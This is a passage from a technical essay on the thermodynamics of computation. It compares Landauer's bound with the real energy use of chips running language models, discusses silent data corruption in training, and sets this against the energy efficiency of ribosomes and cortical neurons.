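The particle in "Why useless memory costs work" got its energy from the signal, and Boyd and colleagues' agents got theirs from the data. In a logic gate, the power supply provides the energy, and the data only open and close switches.

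### Storage and the clock

Any circuit of such gates without loops also turns valid inputs into valid outputs. Memory needs a loop, and the standard storage cell in a processor is a ring of two inverters, each feeding the other. If the first outputs a 0, the second outputs a 1, which holds the first at 0. The opposite arrangement is equally stable, so the ring can store one bit. The ring also has a third balance point near the middle, where both outputs have the same voltage, but there the inverters amplify any small deviation until the ring falls into one of the two stable states.

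With the voltages in the table, a disturbance of 0.4 V on either wire does not change the other inverter's output, and that output pushes the disturbed wire back to its original voltage. Stronger transistors write a new bit by forcing both wires to new values until the ring flips. The ring resembles Landauer's particle in a landscape with two dips, except that the power supply maintains the dips, so they disappear when the power is off. Some devices in "Machines that learn by physical relaxation" settle into a single stable state instead.

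Most of a large model's weights sit in the graphics processor's main memory, which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory reads each bit and rewrites it at full strength every few tens of milliseconds.

Gates also take time to respond, and signals that travel by different routes arrive at different times. Until the slowest signal arrives, many wires carry wrong values, and some switch back and forth several times. Designers therefore let storage cells change only on the ticks of a clock, a regular alternating signal, and make the interval between ticks longer than the slowest route takes, so that only settled values are stored. The section "The bound applied to a chip running a language model" accounts for the energy the clock uses.

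The clock also isolates the logic from temperature. Temperature changes how quickly transistors switch, and a chip that gets too hot lowers its clock speed, which delays the next logical state without changing it.

### Screening off, defined exactly

Let M be the complete physical condition of the machine at one clock tick, including every voltage and the temperature at every point. Let L be the logical state, meaning the bits in all its storage cells, which M determines. Let U be any input that arrives from outside, and let L′ be the logical state at the next tick. The logical state and the input screen off the physical details if

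P(L′ | L, U, M) = P(L′ | L, U)

Someone who knows the bits and the input then gains nothing more from the voltages. For a training run, the logical state L contains the weights, the program, the text and the seed from which the program computes its "random" numbers, so the randomness in ordinary training is part of L.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, developed a general theory of levels with this property. Their introductory example is a computer that runs the command c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They call a coarse description of a system informationally closed if the past of the coarse description predicts its future as well as the past of the full physical description does. In terms of mutual information,

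I[past L; future L] = I[past M; future L]

M's past determines L's past, so the right-hand side equals the left-hand side plus the information that M's past adds once L's past is known. The two sides are therefore equal only if that added information is zero. This is the screening-off condition applied to whole histories, with outside inputs counted as part of L.

In the inverter example, wires at 0.2 V and 0.9 V both count as 0 and both lead to a 1 at the next gate, so the exact voltage doesn't help predict the output. The picture machine fails the test because its exact voltages do help predict the next coarse description. If "dark" means below half a volt and "light" means anything higher, 0.05 V and 0.49 V are both dark, but a small error in the next block could turn 0.49 V light and would leave 0.05 V dark.

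Premise 4 is a claim about influence, which prediction alone does not establish. Rosas and colleagues address this with a second property, causal closure. They group the system's possible physical histories by the forecast they give for the coarse level, then group the coarse histories in the same way. The coarse level is causally closed if the two groupings match, because then every difference that matters to its future is visible at its own level. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers this work, gives the example of a computer, where changing the code reliably controls the hardware whatever the individual electrons do.

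Rosas and colleagues proved that a coarse level is informationally closed exactly when it is causally closed. The proof supports conclusions about interventions only if M includes everything that affects the system. Otherwise, causal closure is a best guess from the available data.

Their theory also includes a test, which mathematicians call strong lumpability. For a process whose next state depends only on its present one, every physical state within a group must have the same total probability of moving into each other group. For example, 0.2 V and 0.9 V, which both count as 0, must be equally likely to produce a 1. Under the weaker version of the property, a description may stay closed for some starting distributions of physical states and not for others. Heat changes how voltages spread out within the range that counts as 0, so warming the chip might then be enough to break the description.

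A real inverter does not pass the test perfectly, because a wire at 0.9 V is slightly closer to being misread than one at 0.2 V. A real machine comes closer to closure the less its physical details add.

### Two claims about independence

People who describe digital computers as indifferent to energy may mean that a machine's logical behaviour does not depend on the energetic details, which is premise 4. They may instead mean that its energy use does not depend on its logical state, which is only roughly true.

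MIT OpenCourseWare notes that designers can build circuits that use almost no power while no bits change, so energy use depends on the data. If a register holds 0000 and the next value is 1111, four wires have to charge, but if it already holds 1111, none do. Gamal Eldin's point that true and false answers use the same energy is therefore an approximation. The section "Whether energy use feeds back into training" gives measurements of this effect.

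The argument about learning holds even though energy use depends on the data. The bits determine which wires switch, and so how much heat the chip gives off, but the heat does not determine the next bits. Heat could influence training only if something carried information about it back into the logical state. A program could do this by reading the chip's power meter and changing the training accordingly, and the reading would then be part of the input U as defined above.

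Training the same models on different chips provides a practical check on premise 4. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta trained tens of models on both NVIDIA and AMD processors, whose circuits differ, and that the training losses agreed to within 0.3%. The agreement is not exact, and similar losses don't establish that the models learned the same functions.

Even healthy chips of the same type can give slightly different results, for a reason that qualifies premise 4. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SDCs in the Wild* that some operations on graphics processors add numbers in whatever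 order the parallel calculations happen to run. When a network card fails, the communication software may also choose a different route, and so add the numbers in a different order. Training on 128 processors instead of 64 changed the loss by more than a faulty processor did.

Timing is part of the physical state M, so in these programs physical details do reach the weights. Heat could be among them, since it affects clock speeds. But this is a property of the software. When Zheng and colleagues forced a fixed order, healthy machines produced identical bits, and training speed changed by less than 0.01%. There is also no apparent reason for the order of additions to favour weights that waste less energy. The differences are also small. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the same fault-free training run of a 135-million-weight model several times, and the final losses differed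 by at most 0.0005.

### When the separation fails

Hardware faults break premise 4 more directly. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, use an industry classification with four outcomes. A fault may leave the program's output unaffected, the hardware may correct it, or the hardware may detect it without being able to correct it. In the remaining case, silent data corruption, the program gets a wrong result and no warning. The main kinds of fault are these:

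- A bit flips in memory. Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits for checking, catch most of these errors.
- A defective arithmetic unit returns a wrong number, often only for certain inputs.
- A fault in the control logic disables an operation or sends it to the wrong place. In the simulations of Tung and colleagues, such faults often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the processor's cores.
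- A worn or marginal circuit is too slow and misses the clock tick.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent rate of silent corruption, based on 35 million GPU-hours of production training at ByteDance. Monitoring found 18 incidents, which were traced to 13 faulty processors. Only three caused a visible failure. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 processors. Google's Gemini team had estimated that such events could affect its training every one to two weeks. The true rate at ByteDance is somewhat higher, because the detector sampled only part of the arithmetic and a separate check found one more faulty processor.

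This is extremely rare per operation. If each processor did 10¹⁴ operations per second, a modest rate for current hardware, they performed more than 10²⁵ operations in total during the monitored period.

The errors also cluster in a few damaged devices. All the incidents Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same processors, though not on every run. When they ran a small training program 50 times on one of these processors, the loss diverged once. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective processors and found error rates from one in a hundred million to 100% on the calculations that had exposed the faults. Clock speeds, thermal limits and counts of corrected memory errors looked normal. Zheng and colleagues regard memory as protected and not a source of silent corruption in their cases, but Lei and colleagues found one memory error in which a single flipped bit escaped the error-correcting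 code.

Only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues studied appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that long periods of intensive computation gradually change the resistance of the circuits until the arithmetic fails. A processor's history of energy use can therefore affect its logic.

Such faults can also change what a network learns. Xia and colleagues tested this by flipping bits in 100,000 numbers at 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Some errors made the loss jump, but later, correct updates repaired the damage. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences at the end of training.

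Faults can disturb training, but the thermodynamic bound would shape the network through them only if the errors pushed the weights towards functions that waste less energy. Nothing in these studies suggests that they do. The closest thing to a systematic bias is that a defective processor may fail only for certain ranges of numbers. Training might conceivably settle on weights that avoid those ranges, but it would do so because the errors affected the loss, not because the weights wasted less energy. Operators also remove such processors when they find them.

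### Medium independence and its price

These circuits are built for a property that philosophers call medium independence. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) traces the term to John Haugeland, who in 1985 described computers as physical versions of formal systems, which remain the same system in any material. Chess, for example, is the same game whether the pieces are wood or pixels. Herbert Simon made a similar observation in 1969, when he wrote that apart from its speed, almost nothing in a digital computer's behaviour reveals what its parts are made of.

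The biophysicist Michael Conrad argued in 1989 that a programmable machine has to leave most of what its material could do unused. The machine must do what the program specifies, so its function cannot depend much on the peculiarities of its material. Otherwise, every new program would require someone to rebuild the hardware.

Chirimuuta illustrates this with someone signalling with an arm. Each signal carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, and many more if every distinguishable angle counts, though it is then easier to misread. A code that relies on the arm's range of movement is also harder to transfer to a different object. She adds that a digital machine must use further resources to stop the unused properties from interfering, for instance by running fans to keep temperature from disturbing the voltages.

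From this she argues that the brain is unlikely to work like a digital computer. Nervous systems evolved under tight limits on energy and materials, and the way to process information with the least of both is to use as many properties of living cells as possible. If the fine details of the cells made no difference to thinking, their capacity would go to waste, and "evolution could not afford to be so wasteful".

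She concludes that brains lack what she calls practical medium independence, though she accepts that existing digital computers have it. A system has this property if some formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly run that description on a fundamentally different material.

According to Chirimuuta, Zoe Drayson objects that such arguments misunderstand the original claim. Drayson accepts that the physical properties of neurons affect how the brain processes information. But she argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, which is not tied to any material, so computation in neurons is as medium-independent as computation in electronics. Chirimuuta replies that engineers built computers to implement formal systems, whereas nobody has shown that the brain implements one. Neuroscientists leave physical details out of their models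 for convenience, but those details may still matter to the brain. And even if the brain does implement a formal system, the claim that its computation is medium-independent has little content if running that system on another material would take "a data centre the size of Asia".

Drayson's point is about what computation is, and Chirimuuta's is about the resources it uses, so both could be right. Neither point affects a network on a digital chip, where they agree that the material does not matter to the computation. The resource argument does not fully support its conclusion. Cells do restore signals where accuracy matters, since they store genes in four discrete letters and use energy to correct copying errors. Rosas and colleagues also suggest that thermodynamics could favour closed levels in living things, because controlling a system through its coarse properties takes less energy. For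 example, heating a glass of water is far easier than changing the momentum of one chosen molecule.

How much of the brain's detail matters is therefore an empirical question. Chirimuuta herself cites a 2018 comparison in which an extremely simplified model of the visual cortex performed surprisingly well against a more detailed one. She leaves for future work an estimate of the resources needed to simulate the chemistry of a neural circuit.

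## The bound applied to a chip running a language model

The bound on useless memory applies to a system with a state s, a signal with a value x, and an energy that depends on both. Comparing it with a real chip first requires deciding what in the chip counts as the state, the signal, and the energy.

A cell of the graphics processor's main memory fits the description well. A transistor connects the cell's capacitor to a wire. The state is the charge Q, the signal is the wire's voltage V, and the energy is

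E(Q, V) = Q²/2C − QV

where C is the cell's capacitance. While the transistor connects the two, charge flows until Q is close to CV, where the energy is lowest, and thermal noise makes it fluctuate slightly around that value. The cell therefore behaves like the particle in the landscape with two dips. A change in the voltage does work, and the flow of charge that follows turns energy into heat.

Each switch between the two voltages produces heat equal to half the capacitance times the square of the voltage difference. With plausible round figures of 10⁻¹⁴ farads and 1 volt, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or about 1.2 million kT. If the program writes bits that look like coin tosses, the voltage switches on half of the writes, so the average heat is about 600,000 kT per write. The old bit contains no information about the new one, so all of it is nonpredictive, and it accounts for 0.69 kT of the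 heat, or about one part in a million. For the particle with the same kind of signal, the share was 28%, because its dips differed by only 4.6 kT.

Between reads and writes, the transistor disconnects the cell from the wire, so the wire's voltage does no work on it. A stored bit therefore requires this energy only when the processor accesses it.

In this mapping, memory is predictive if it helps to predict the next voltage on a wire, which depends on what the program moves next. Suppose a cell holds one bit of a number that helps the model recognise French, and the program then overwrites it with part of an unrelated number. The bit helped to predict text, but it contained no information about the next voltage, so it counts as nonpredictive. A program that wrote every random number twice in a row to the same cell would produce a lot of predictive memory without predicting any text.

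A processor doesn't satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. What it reads from a cell affects what it later writes there, so the system influences its own signal. The storage cells beside the arithmetic units are rings of inverters that draw power continuously, so they have their own energy source. The formula therefore doesn't give the exact waste, but its value for one stored bit at one access can never exceed kT ln 2, which limits how much waste the theorem can account for.

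One could instead treat the whole chip as the system and the incoming tokens as the signal, so that the theorem would be about predicting text. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as 50,257 tokens, so a token contains at most 15.6 bits. The formula compares the chip's state only with the present token and the next one, so the bound is at most 10.8 kT, or 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, per token. This applies only while the model reads a prompt or training text, because a model that is generating text chooses the next token itself. This interpretation best matches the intuition behind extending the theorem to neural networks, but it gives the smallest bound.

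### A ceiling for one generated token

Memory cells give a larger number. A language model generates text one token at a time, and for each new token it uses information about all the earlier ones. The program keeps this information in a cache to avoid recalculating it. For each earlier token, every layer of the network stores keys, which determine how much later tokens draw on it, and values, which are the content they draw. Each layer has several units called heads, and each head stores its own keys and values.

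Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8 heads that store keys and values, and that every key and value consists of 128 numbers of 16 bits. This is a plausible shape for a model with about 70 billion weights. The cache then takes up

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 ≈ 2.6 million bits per token

With 8,192 tokens of text, that is 2.1 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 2.7 gigabytes. The theorem's contribution is largest if every bit counts as nonpredictive and adds kT ln 2 each time the model generates a token. The total is then 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per token.

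This is far too generous, since the cached numbers don't change from one token to the next and training has made them useful for prediction. The result also doesn't depend much on the exact configuration. GPT-3, with 96 layers of 96 heads and a context of 2,048 tokens, gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules at the same 16-bit precision. The 80-layer model with a context of a million tokens would give 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ joules.

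Tkachenko (2025) estimates in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks* that Llama 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion weights, uses about 4 joules per generated token, or about 65 billion times the ceiling. The estimate comes from published data and the specifications of two Nvidia processors, the A100 and the H800. Newer chips are more efficient, but a hundredfold drop in energy use would still leave the figure at 650 million times the ceiling.

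The accounting can be made more generous still by including the weights, or every arithmetic operation.

| What the calculation charges at kT ln 2 per bit | Joules per token |
|---|---|
| The identity of one token | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| The cache for 8,192 tokens | 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| The cache and 65 billion 16-bit weights | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Every arithmetic operation, at 16 bits each (Tkachenko) | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
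| For comparison, estimated actual use (Tkachenko) | 4 |

Even the figure in the fourth row is 80 million times smaller than the actual energy use. Tkachenko estimates that training the language model DeepSeek V3 takes 0.2 joules per token, or 4 million times his Landauer figure. Training can use less energy per token than generation because it processes many tokens together. Mamaluy and colleagues explain that training multiplies whole matrices by each other, while generation multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers. Generation therefore does less arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. DeepSeek V3 also saves energy by using only some of its weights for each token.

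### From the Landauer limit to the whole machine

Mamaluy and colleagues put the energies of individual operations on one scale. The basic operation is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Matrix multiplication repeats this step and makes up most of the work in a language model.

| Operation | Joules | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
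| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Switching once at the reliability floor, about 100 kT | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 140 |
| Switching one advanced transistor | 3–5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10,000–17,000 |
| One multiply-accumulate, logic only | 10⁻¹³ to 5 × 10⁻¹² | 35 million to 1.7 billion |
| One operation, whole system | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.5 to 35 billion |

The reliability floor exists because heat occasionally pushes a bit over an energy barrier. The chance of this is roughly e^(−E/kT) for a barrier of height E. A large processor has about 100 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second, so heat has up to 10²⁰ chances per second to cause an error. With barriers of 30 kT there would be about ten million errors per second, and with 50 kT about one per minute. At 100 kT there would almost certainly be none in the age of the universe. A deterministic computer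 therefore can't get close to the Landauer limit just by using less energy for each switch.

Real transistors use 70 to 120 times the minimum energy. The figure in the table is for a transistor whose control terminal surrounds the current-carrying channel. Mamaluy and colleagues calculated it from a capacitance of about 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ farads, which they obtained by simulating the device's physics.

The next increase comes from the number of switches. If one switch takes 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, the lowest-energy multiply-accumulate in the table corresponds to about 2,500 switches. The logic figures come from a 2014 paper by the engineer Mark Horowitz, so they may overstate what current circuits use, but the number of switches is a property of digital arithmetic. Even if every switch ran at the reliability floor, 2,500 of them would use 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At that rate, a model with 65 billion weights would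 use about 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ joules per token for arithmetic, still more than a thousand times Tkachenko's Landauer figure.

The last row also includes moving the data. Fetching one number from memory can take hundreds of picojoules (10⁻¹² joules), far more than multiplying it. Cooling and power delivery then multiply the total by 1.1 to 1.5.

Tkachenko gives a much lower figure of 0.5 picojoules per operation for the latest Nvidia chips. Llama 65B needs about 130 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. At the estimated 4 joules per token, it uses about 31 picojoules per operation, which is within the range in the table. At 0.5 picojoules per operation, a token would take only 0.065 joules. The lower figure is probably for a processor doing arithmetic at full speed, while the higher one includes the energy used to fetch data and the energy the processor uses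 while it waits. The higher figure is about 700 million times the minimum energy needed to erase 16 bits, close to the billionfold gap that Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave without defining the operation.

### Why the gap exists

Wolpert and colleagues call Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. The bound depends only on how much the uncertainty about a system's state falls between the start and end of a process. A processor handling one request after another returns to much the same distribution of states after each cycle, so the uncertainty barely falls and the bound is about zero. The figure in the fourth row of the first table is larger only because every operation is counted as a separate erasure.

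A computer can also reach the bound only if its designer is free to use any physical process. Real computers have to finish quickly, repeat the same steps on every tick of a clock, and consist of separate parts. Wolpert and colleagues explain that essentially any such constraint forces a machine to produce entropy, and so to release more heat than Landauer's minimum.

One source of this waste is the mismatch cost. Every physical process that carries out a computation has some starting distribution, q₀, for which it wastes the least. If the actual starting distribution is p₀, then

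entropy production = least entropy production + D(p₀‖q₀) − D(p₁‖q₁)

where p₁ and q₁ are the distributions that p₀ and q₀ turn into. D(p‖q) is the average of ln(p/q) under p, and measures how far p is from q. It is zero only if they are the same.

Suppose a device erases random bits without waste, so it releases kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT, per bit whatever the data. If the data are 0 nine times out of ten, their uncertainty is only 0.33 nats, and a device suited to them could release as little as 0.33 kT. The other 0.37 kT is the mismatch cost. In the formula, D(p₀‖q₀) is 0.37 nats, and the last term is zero because the bit always ends up as 0. If the data are always 0, there is nothing to erase and all of the heat is waste.

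This is hard to avoid on a clocked chip, because the circuits are the same on every tick, which fixes q₀, while the distribution of the data changes as the program runs. The eraser in the example would release kT ln 2 again on the next tick, although its register was already blank. Wolpert and colleagues state the general law that a system repeating exactly the same physical process produces entropy each time unless its distribution of states has stopped changing.

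Dividing a machine into parts increases the heat it must release. Suppose two bits are random but always equal. Together they contain one bit of uncertainty, so erasing them must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. If separate circuits erase them, neither can use the fact that the other holds a copy, and together they release at least 2kT ln 2. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield showed that modules lose energy when they cannot store information about the modules around them, a general result that Fell describes in *“Grit in the Gears” Costs Energy in Modular Information Systems*. Good design can reduce this loss but cannot remove it completely.

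These two costs don't explain why the gap is so large. If every circuit is an ideal eraser for random bits, the Landauer minimum, the mismatch cost and the modularity cost add up to exactly kT ln 2 per erased bit. The fourth row of the first table already counts that amount for every operation, and its figure is 80 million times too small.

Speed adds more. For a process that takes a fixed time, the entropy production is at least

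(Σ|p₀ − p₁|)² / 2A

where the sum runs over all the states and A is the average number of times that the system jumps between states during the process. When a device erases a random bit, the sum is 1. If the bit has time to jump back and forth 100 times on average, the minimum is 0.005 nats, and if it makes only the half a jump that erasure needs on average, the minimum is 1 nat. A fast erasure therefore has to waste about kT, which is again tiny compared with what chips use.

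Another theorem, which can give larger minimums, limits the precision of steady processes that move something, such as charge or heat. To keep random variation in the amount moved to 1% of the average, such a process must produce at least 20,000 nats of entropy. At 300 kelvin this corresponds to 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, about twice what an advanced transistor uses to switch. The theorem does not apply directly to a clocked chip, because the chip is not a steady process and its voltages only have to land on the correct side of a threshold.

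Engineers can explain most of the heat without these theorems, since it comes from abruptly charging and discharging wires at a voltage high enough to keep bits reliable. The theorems concern how much of the heat is unavoidable in a machine that has to be fast, clocked and modular. Wolpert and colleagues say that scientists still have a very limited understanding of this. They are confident that the answer lies in these constraints, but present it as a research programme.

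### Minimum costs of particular algorithms

Two papers from 2026 calculate thermodynamic minimums for specific algorithms. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, study a program that fits a straight line through the origin to n data points, each consisting of an x and a y. The program reads the data, stores one number (the slope of the line) and erases the rest. Its minimum energy is

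kT ln 2 × (uncertainty about the data − uncertainty about the slope)

with both uncertainties in bits. They assume the standard 32-bit format, in which a number drawn from a bell curve contains about 26.5 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the true slope is 2 and the noise in y has the same spread as x. Since x partly predicts y, a data point contains about 51.8 bits rather than 53. For 1,000 points, the minimum is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

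The precision of the format accounts for about 90% of this minimum. Cutting the precision from 24 bits to 8, as in a 16-bit format common in machine learning, would reduce the minimum by about 60%. Less noisy data also reduce the minimum, because y then adds less new information. Both effects fit the intuition that a learner saves energy by handling only useful information.

The slope hardly affects the minimum, because it is a single number that becomes less uncertain as the program gets more data. With 1,000 points, their approximation puts its uncertainty at about 19.6 bits. A program that ignored the task and returned the first x would store a number with 26.5 bits of uncertainty. Its minimum would be lower, because it keeps more of the information it was given. The difference is only 7 bits in almost 52,000, but the program with the lower minimum has learned nothing, so Landauer's bound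 would be a poor guide to good learning even for an ideal machine.

D'Ambrosia and colleagues also find that using the fitted line requires almost no energy, since multiplying x by a fixed slope can be undone, apart from rounding. They expect this to change in models with many parameters, where the output doesn't determine the input.

In *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing*, Abeywardena and Draper (2026) calculate the mismatch cost of a program that repairs damaged messages. The sender adds three check bits to every four bits of data, some of the seven are lost on the way, and the receiver reconstructs the lost bits by repeatedly passing estimates between the bits and the checks. Even this small program can reach about 4.2 million states.

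They compare different assumptions about which starting distribution the hardware suits best. The program takes the same steps in each case, but the mismatch cost differs, so the energy depends on the hardware even though the function stays the same, as the argument about neural networks requires. They also find that the cost follows a different pattern for damage the program can repair than for damage it can't. So a computer need not use the same energy for successes and failures, even in theory, which is another reason to treat Gamal Eldin's claim about true and false answers as approximate.

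The result is limited because the paper chooses the distributions that suit the hardware instead of deriving them from a real circuit. The paper also leaves out the energy used by memory, although it notes that memory access can dominate the energy use of real systems.

### What a designer can do about it

The bound on useless memory does not currently help chip designers. Removing every useless bit from the cache would save at most 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules out of 4. Smaller capacitances, fewer switches per calculation and shorter distances between memory and arithmetic could save far more.

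Mamaluy and colleagues cite a US Department of Energy roadmap with targets of a hundredfold improvement in the energy efficiency of microelectronics within ten years and a thousandfold within twenty. They argue that better digital switches alone won't meet these targets, because even the most efficient digital multiply-accumulate needs thousands of switching events. They suggest analog circuits that do the same calculation with a few charge transfers. After a thousandfold improvement, a token that now takes 4 joules would take 4 millijoules, still 80,000 times Tkachenko's Landauer figure.

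Reversible logic is the only digital approach that could in principle go below the Landauer limit. It requires two changes to ordinary circuits. The first is to charge wires gradually, which engineers call adiabatic switching. If the supply voltage rises slowly along with the wire's, little energy is lost in between. For a wire of capacitance C that charges through a resistance R over a time t much longer than RC, the loss is about

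CV² × RC/t

An abrupt switch loses ½CV² however good the transistor is. For the wire in the previous section, with a capacitance of 10⁻¹⁵ farads and a supply of 0.8 volts, that is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. With a resistance of 10,000 ohms, RC is 10⁻¹¹ seconds, so spreading the charging over a nanosecond reduces the loss fiftyfold. Reducing it to kT ln 2 would take about 2.2 microseconds, or more than 2,000 cycles of a typical clock. Transistors also leak current constantly, so a very slow circuit can lose more through leakage than it saves.

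The second change is to stop erasing information. To recover the energy on a wire, the circuit needs a record of whether the wire is charged, just as the person in Landauer's example has to know which dip the particle is in. The circuit therefore has to keep enough information to reconstruct every earlier value. If a chip kept all the intermediate results for one token of Llama 65B, at 16 bits per operation, it would need about 260 gigabytes of memory. It could then run the calculation backwards to clear them. Clearing them in stages takes less memory but more steps.

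Neither change is enough by itself. A NOT gate in an ordinary chip is logically reversible but still wastes energy because it switches abruptly. Wolpert and colleagues add that even a computer that calculates reversibly dissipates energy when it overwrites the old input with a new one.

The processors that train and run large language models in 2026 do not use reversible logic. Reversible algorithms exist for linear regression and gradient descent, and D'Ambrosia and colleagues cite them before analysing the irreversible versions. The practical obstacle, according to Abeywardena and Draper, is that avoiding waste completely would require extremely slow operation and precise control of the circuit's microscopic behaviour.

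### Whether reaching the limit would change what a network learns

If engineers built a chip that ran close to the limit, its effect on learning would depend on its design. A reversible chip would be slow but reliable, so gradient descent on it would produce the same weights as on today's chips.

The other approach is to use less energy per switch and accept some errors. Mamaluy and colleagues note that error-tolerant tasks, such as running a neural network, can operate below the reliability floor. With barriers of 20 kT, the rough rule gives one error per 500 million switches. At 2,500 switches per multiply-accumulate, running Llama 65B would produce over 300,000 errors per token.

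If a network trained on such a chip, heat would influence what it learned. Errors that changed the output would raise the loss, so gradient descent would favour weights that predicted well despite them, and the best weights would depend on the chip's temperature. Premise 4 would then be false for that machine. But training would push the network to tolerate errors, not to discard useless memory. One way to tolerate errors is to store the same information several times, which could increase the memory that the theorem counts as nonpredictive.

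The price of energy could also affect learning by changing how much data a company chooses to train on. D'Ambrosia and colleagues model a company that sells predictions from a fitted line, earns more when they are accurate, and pays for the minimum energy of training. In their example, the average squared error of a prediction from n data points, relative to the noise, is (n − 1)/(n − 2). It falls from 1.125 with 10 data points to 1.010 with 100 and 1.001 with 1,000, so each additional point improves the line by less. As energy becomes more expensive, the most profitable number of data points falls, and the line becomes slightly less accurate.

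This is a real effect of energy on the learned function, but it doesn't require the chip to be near the limit. A company that pays for 4 joules per token has a much stronger reason to economise than one that pays for 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The section "Whether energy use feeds back into training" examines how such decisions affect the training of real networks.

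## Brains and cells also run above the limit

Chips use far more energy than the Landauer limit, but that gap is not enough to explain why heat doesn't influence what a network learns. Living things also run above the limit, some by about as much as a chip. If a large gap protected a function from energetic pressure, it would protect the functions of the brain.

### The ribosome

A ribosome builds a protein by joining amino acids in the order that a copy of a gene specifies. Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017), in *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, calculated the least energy that any physical process could use to do this. They treated the task as writing a string in a 20-letter alphabet, with one letter for each kind of amino acid. Each position starts with an equal chance of holding any of the 20, an uncertainty of ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and ends with only one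 possibility. The minimum is therefore 3.0 kT per amino acid, or 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

A ribosome uses four molecules of ATP per amino acid, two to attach the amino acid to a carrier molecule and two to join it to the chain. That is 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 26 times the minimum, so the factor of ten that Wolpert and colleagues give understates the gap. Copying DNA takes 12 ATP per letter, which is 165 times its minimum of kT ln 4.

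These multiples depend on what the calculation includes. If it treats every amino acid molecule as distinct, the minimum for a protein rises 1.6-fold and the ribosome is about 16 times above it. Kempes and colleagues also left out the entropy lost when molecules spread through the cell are joined into a single chain, and including it would bring the ribosome still closer to the minimum.

A whole cell can use much more energy per amino acid than a single ribosome does. Most of the protein that the smallest bacteria make replaces damaged protein, so each amino acid that contributes to growth takes more than ten times as much energy as in the largest bacteria. In yeast and mammalian cells, the energy per amino acid of growth is close to that of a single ribosome.

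All this is consistent with strong selection for efficiency, but Kempes and colleagues say it doesn't prove such selection occurred. Perhaps most chemical processes that could do the job would be about as efficient.

### The cortex

Neurons are much further from the limit. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that a neuron's computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as the physical ideal. They calculated how much ATP the cortex uses for computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, and for communication, which mostly means sending pulses to other neurons. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts cortical computation at only 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, compared with the 20 watts of glucose that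 the whole brain is usually said to use.

The division between computation and communication is partly a matter of judgement. In an earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), Levy and Calvert put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at just over 20 times as much. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) classed 99.998% of a neuron's energy use as communication, and predicted that one aspect of the remaining computation runs close to the limit.

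The 2020 version gives a rate of about 7 bits per second for each neuron. With roughly 20 billion neurons in the cortex, 0.2 watts works out to about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per bit, or 500 million times the Landauer limit.

Another estimate, in Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025), assumes that the brain uses 20 watts, that it has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to the next), and that each neuron fires 0.7 times per second on average. Under these assumptions, each synaptic event uses between 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 10 to 100 million times the energy needed to erase one bit.

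Measurements in blowflies also put the energy used per bit far above the Landauer limit, though the reported figures are inconsistent. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, Laughlin and colleagues found that one bit of visual information takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, "or equivalently" 10,000 molecules of ATP. But 10,000 molecules of ATP release only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. The figure in joules is about 17 million times the Landauer limit, and the figure in ATP is about 280,000 times the limit.

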